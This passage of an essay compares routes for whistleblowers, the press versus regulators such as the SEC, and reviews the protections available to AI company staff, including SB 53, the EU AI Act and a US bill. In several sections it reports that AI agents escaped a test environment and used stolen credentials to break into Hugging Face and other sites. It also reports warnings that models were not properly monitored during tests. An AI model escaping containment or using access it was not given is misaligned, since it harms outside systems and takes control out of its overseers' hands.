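| Peiter Zatko, Twitter | Executives; the SEC and other agencies in July 2022; the press in August | Senate hearing; no known SEC penalty | Lost his job before he filed |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook | The SEC in April 2024; a book in March 2025 | Senate hearing; no known SEC penalty | An order not to promote her book |

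Wylie's sequence was the closest to Haugen's. He had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He talked to Carole Cadwalladr for about a year before *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published. He had never worked for Facebook, so it could not dismiss him or hold him to an employment contract.

The SEC's case was simpler than the ones Haugen later proposed. Facebook had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, but for more than two years it told investors only that such misuse might happen. Investigators could check that statement against the date Facebook learned of the misuse. In her complaints, Haugen mostly asked the SEC to compare optimistic statements about safety with research whose meaning Facebook disputed. The SEC also objected that Facebook had told reporters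 in 2017 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, so part of the SEC's evidence came from Facebook's answers to journalists. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the charges.

Zhang, a data scientist, spent much of her time at Facebook reporting networks of fake accounts that helped politicians, including the president of Honduras. When the company dismissed her in 2020, she refused about $64,000 in severance pay because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. She then posted a long farewell memo for colleagues, and BuzzFeed News published parts of it without her consent. She later said she had given documents to a US law enforcement agency. Her account reached the press first mainly because she lost control of an internal document, which could happen to anyone who writes a frank memo on their last day.

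Zatko's case is the clearest example of going to regulators first. Twitter's former head of security complained to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department about weak security and misleading statements. Whistleblower Aid, which had also represented Haugen, helped him. The complaint reached the press through Congress about seven weeks later. Zatko had already signed a settlement with Twitter, reportedly worth about $7 million, that restricted what he could say in public but left him free to complain to government agencies and testify to Congress.

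Wynn-Williams's case shows that filing with a regulator first protects little beyond the report itself. A former policy director at Facebook, she complained to the SEC about the company's dealings with China almost a year before she published her memoir, *Careless People*. The day after the book came out, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it, relying on a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee that April. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Meta was trying to fine her $50,000 for each breach of the order.

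The only large SEC penalty in the table followed a press investigation, which favours Haugen's route. But the comparison is biased, because whistleblowers who succeed by going to a regulator first often stay anonymous. The two people who shared $12 million in Doe's case, for example, appear in no table of famous whistleblowers. The SEC cases people have heard of are therefore mostly its failures and stories that journalists had already told.

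### Thirty cases and a proposal for an AI office

A larger sample helps a little. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to record who each whistleblower was, whom they told and what happened to them.

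Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report, over 80 percent had gone outside it. Many people evidently try their employer first and look elsewhere when that fails. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57 percent) certainly suffered retaliation. Three more may have, but information is missing, and counting them would raise the share to 67 percent. At least eight were harassed, at least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half of the 30.

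These figures support protecting whistleblowers more clearly than they support any particular order of disclosure. "Outside" includes both newspapers and government agencies, and the retaliation figure combines people who took every route. The sample is also small and drawn from famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something. It leaves out people who gave up after a regulator ignored them, whose cases are the most important for judging whether telling a regulator works. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits but note that other studies without the same bias towards famous cases also find that whistleblowers turn to outside channels over time.

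The study also provides limited evidence on whether losing an award would keep people from talking to journalists. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and only 17 percent seemed to want a reward from outside their organisation. These figures might suggest that the *Doe* ruling will deter few people, but only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is little help in predicting how people behave when millions of dollars are available.

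For AI, the researchers propose a dedicated whistleblower office, modelled partly on the SEC's. It would pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, probably more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, because people at AI companies may give up unusually high pay. The penalties would have to exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a secure website. The law would forbid retaliation, and people facing threats of violence could get witness protection.

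Other recommendations address problems the SEC already has. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say that only 30 to 50 people sort the tips. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff to process tips properly, publicity and training so that employees know the office exists, and public endorsements to build trust in it.

They also suggest a service that advises people before they report, including on whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Such a service could have helped Doe, who says nobody told him he might be eligible for an award until he hired new lawyers, long after the congressional committee had written to him.

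## The case that Haugen's route does not fit AI companies

Nobody has set up the AI whistleblower office that Beri and Baker propose, so people at AI companies mostly have to use laws that Congress wrote after financial scandals. The argument that Haugen's route fits AI companies poorly rests on four differences: many of the risks AI staff fear break no law, some developers have no public shareholders, the harm often has not happened yet, and the evidence can be dangerous to publish.

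### Risks that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The letter described risks ranging from misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction.

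The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous reporting process, support open criticism, and refrain from retaliating against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

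OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if one had foreseen this and told a government body. Federal protections for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations.

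Haugen's lawyers got around a similar problem by basing her complaints on Facebook's public statements. An employee of an AI company can do the same if the company has made a public statement that its internal files contradict.

California has made that easier with SB 53, which prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, without requiring proof that the statements mattered to investors. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a published safety promise can now be illegal. The law does much less for an employee who thinks the company's plans are honestly described but reckless.

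### Companies without public shareholders

Haugen's complaints concerned a listed company, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the open letter appeared. This difference matters less than it seems, because the laws against securities fraud also cover private companies that sell shares to investors. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, which never listed, with deceiving its investors. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that the SEC's rules on whistleblowers' contracts also apply to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

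Employees of private AI companies have less consistent protection from retaliation. Dodd-Frank bans retaliation by any employer, so someone at a private AI company who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC has the same claim as someone at Meta. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers reports to a supervisor or a member of Congress, but it generally applies only to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to their contractors. An employee of a private AI company who tells only a senator will usually have no claim under either law.

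The larger handicap is practical. A private company makes fewer public statements to investors, and few employees see what it tells them in confidence. Its shares also have no market price that could fall when the truth comes out, and the investors suing Meta rely on such a fall.

Fewer of the leading AI developers are now private. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed reports with the SEC for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public the same month, and its registration statement was public by October. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November. Fortune (2026) reported that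 in September OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

A registration statement gives a whistleblower a better target than most of what Haugen had, because under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But a company that lists its dangers in detail leaves less to expose. Anthropic's filing, for example, warned that the government would probably keep singling it out for scrutiny. The SEC's 2019 case against Facebook shows the limits of such warnings. Facebook had described the misuse of data as something that might happen when it knew that it already had. An AI company would run the same risk if it described an escape from a test environment as a possibility when it knew that one had already happened.

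Other regulators can act against companies that are not publicly listed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer law, which worked better than securities law against Meta. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Then, on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

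### Warnings about harm that has not happened

On the day the open letter appeared, the journalist Casey Newton compared the AI staff with Haugen in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* He described a familiar pattern in which a technology company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding, and some of them speak out. He wrote that Haugen's disclosures about Meta had followed this pattern.

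But Newton found little in the new warnings that resembled her evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, had made one specific complaint. He told *The New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought people who signed such letters failed to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, though he allowed that their contracts might have stopped them from saying more. He also defended warnings about problems that have not happened yet, since journalists issue them too and sometimes help prevent the problem.

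The objection also has legal force, because a forecast of catastrophe does not give a regulator evidence comparable to Haugen's slides. The slides recorded what Instagram's users had already told researchers, and anyone could compare them with Zuckerberg's testimony.

Newton wrote that the harms from language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", but that is out of date. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

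A forecast can also become evidence once it comes true. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress cited this account, which came from *The New York Times*. This record of a dated warning, a refusal and a breach is much closer to Haugen's than anything the signatories offered in 2024.

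(The public did not learn of the breach from an insider, though. Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced it. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves traces there, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing some AI failures than they had of measuring Instagram's effects.)

Warnings without documents can still reach a large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that AI companies "are gambling with our lives". He claimed that executives privately fear a catastrophe while racing to build the technology (Hajdari, 2026). His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits it with bringing three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same legislation. By early October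 he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded by calling for a halt to Anthropic's share offering until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims, The Next Web reported in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The offering went ahead in November. Coxon got attention faster than Haugen did, but an investigator cannot establish what executives privately fear without their messages or testimony.

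### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Haugen's documents embarrassed Facebook but did not show anyone how to attack it. An AI employee's evidence might include an unfixed security hole, a way around a model's safeguards or a technique that a rival government would like to copy. Publishing such evidence could cause the harm the employee wants to prevent, and it gives the employer a respectable reason to fire them.

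The two sides can disagree about which of these motives was at work. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he had shared a memo about the company's weak security with its board, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him.

One answer is to give the technical detail to the government and only the conclusions to the press. Federal trade secret law supports this. It gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who gives it to a journalist.

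The weak point in this plan is that documents given to Congress can leak. Haugen's SEC complaints reached *60 Minutes* through a congressional source, and a 2024 letter to the SEC about OpenAI, marked "strictly confidential", reached the press the same way. Those leaks did little damage because neither set of papers explained how to break into anything. The SEC's staff also specialize mainly in securities and may not know what to do with a report about a model's safeguards. This objection is stronger than the other three, and it is a good reason to tell a suitable agency first and to keep the most sensitive details out of the copies that go to legislators.

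### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts

The 2024 letter to the SEC is the best available test of whether Haugen's route works at an AI company, because the complaint behind it did not depend on predictions about AI.

It followed a dispute over exit agreements. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company. He believed refusing would cost him equity that the press valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He disclosed this on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May, and Vox published an investigation of the agreements six days later. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the article. It soon promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from theirs, except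 where the obligation was mutual.

On 1 July the lawyer Stephen Kohn, who also represented John Doe, wrote to the SEC's chair for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had recently filed a complaint. As Whistleblower Network News summarised the letter, it alleged that OpenAI's agreements had broken the law in four ways:

- their non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC
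- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations
- staff had to waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers

The Washington Post first reported the story. Senator Grassley's office then gave the Associated Press a copy of the letter and said it came from legally protected whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

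On paper, the OpenAI complaint was stronger than any of Haugen's, because reading a contract shows whether it makes an exception for the SEC, and nobody has to prove what investors would have thought. The SEC also had precedents. In 2015 it sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with clients. Yet AIWI says no SEC action on the OpenAI complaint has become public.

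Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2024. Press Herald (2024) reported that Grassley wrote in August to ask how staff could now go to federal regulators without penalty. In October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it tells staff that they may report to agencies such as the SEC. In a preliminary evaluation, AIWI found significant problems with the policy, including that its protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding.

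OpenAI had changed its exit agreements before Kohn wrote his letter, so Kokotajlo and Vox deserve the credit for that change. The complaint may have helped produce the later policy. As with Haugen, the press got the quickest result, and any part the SEC may have played cannot be seen from public information.

### The October 2026 firings

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

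OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

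The researchers gave three separate explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to Koch, she said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

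In a joint letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they denied leaking to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to limit METR's access and that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Someone hiding a leak would probably use disappearing messages, but many security workers use them routinely. Wang's explanation does not involve METR, so the three cases may not have the same cause. Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, makes a fair point about timing. On 12 September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for outside evaluators a great idea, and two days before the firings, OpenAI had signed a White House accord that included outside evaluation.

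None of the three is known to have approached a regulator, legislator or reporter before OpenAI dismissed them, so they did not follow Haugen's route. Their case exposes a gap in that route, because Dodd-Frank protects people who report to the SEC, and METR is a private nonprofit. AI companies increasingly rely on evaluators like METR to check their safety claims, but an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company allows has no more protection under Dodd-Frank than one who tells a newspaper.

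On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November, but its signatories were in the minority and could not compel an answer. Casar had already complained in September that OpenAI was unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested, according to his office.

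### What the law now offers AI staff

Two laws written with AI in mind now protect some of these people, and a US bill would protect more.

| Law | Who can use it | Whom they must tell | Does it protect disclosure to the press? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | No | In force since January 2026 |
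| EU AI Act, through the EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learned of a breach through work | Their employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Yes, if authorities fail to act or in urgent cases | Protection in force since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors who work on AI | A federal regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | No | A bill, not known to have passed |

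AIWI praises SB 53 for requiring only a reasonable belief, for shifting the burden of proof towards the employer and for letting courts order a company to stop retaliating. Critics say it covers too few people and dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. SB 53's whistleblower provision does not cover an engineer on a product team who happens to find a problem, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider that threshold too high, and an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach might well not have met it. METR is also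 not on the law's list of recipients for disclosures.

The EU's rules come closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. The AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, usually within three months. It also protects them if they have good reason to fear imminent danger or irreversible damage, or to think that the authorities would not deal with the breach. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and workers enforce their protection through the courts of member states. A researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel but would struggle to rely on the directive against a Californian employer.

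The American bill deals most directly with the complaint that AI's dangers are legal. The bill, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also override non-disclosure agreements and forced arbitration, and provide double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If either version became law, an AI company employee who copied Haugen would be protected for telling regulators and Congress about such a danger, but still not for telling *The Wall Street Journal*.
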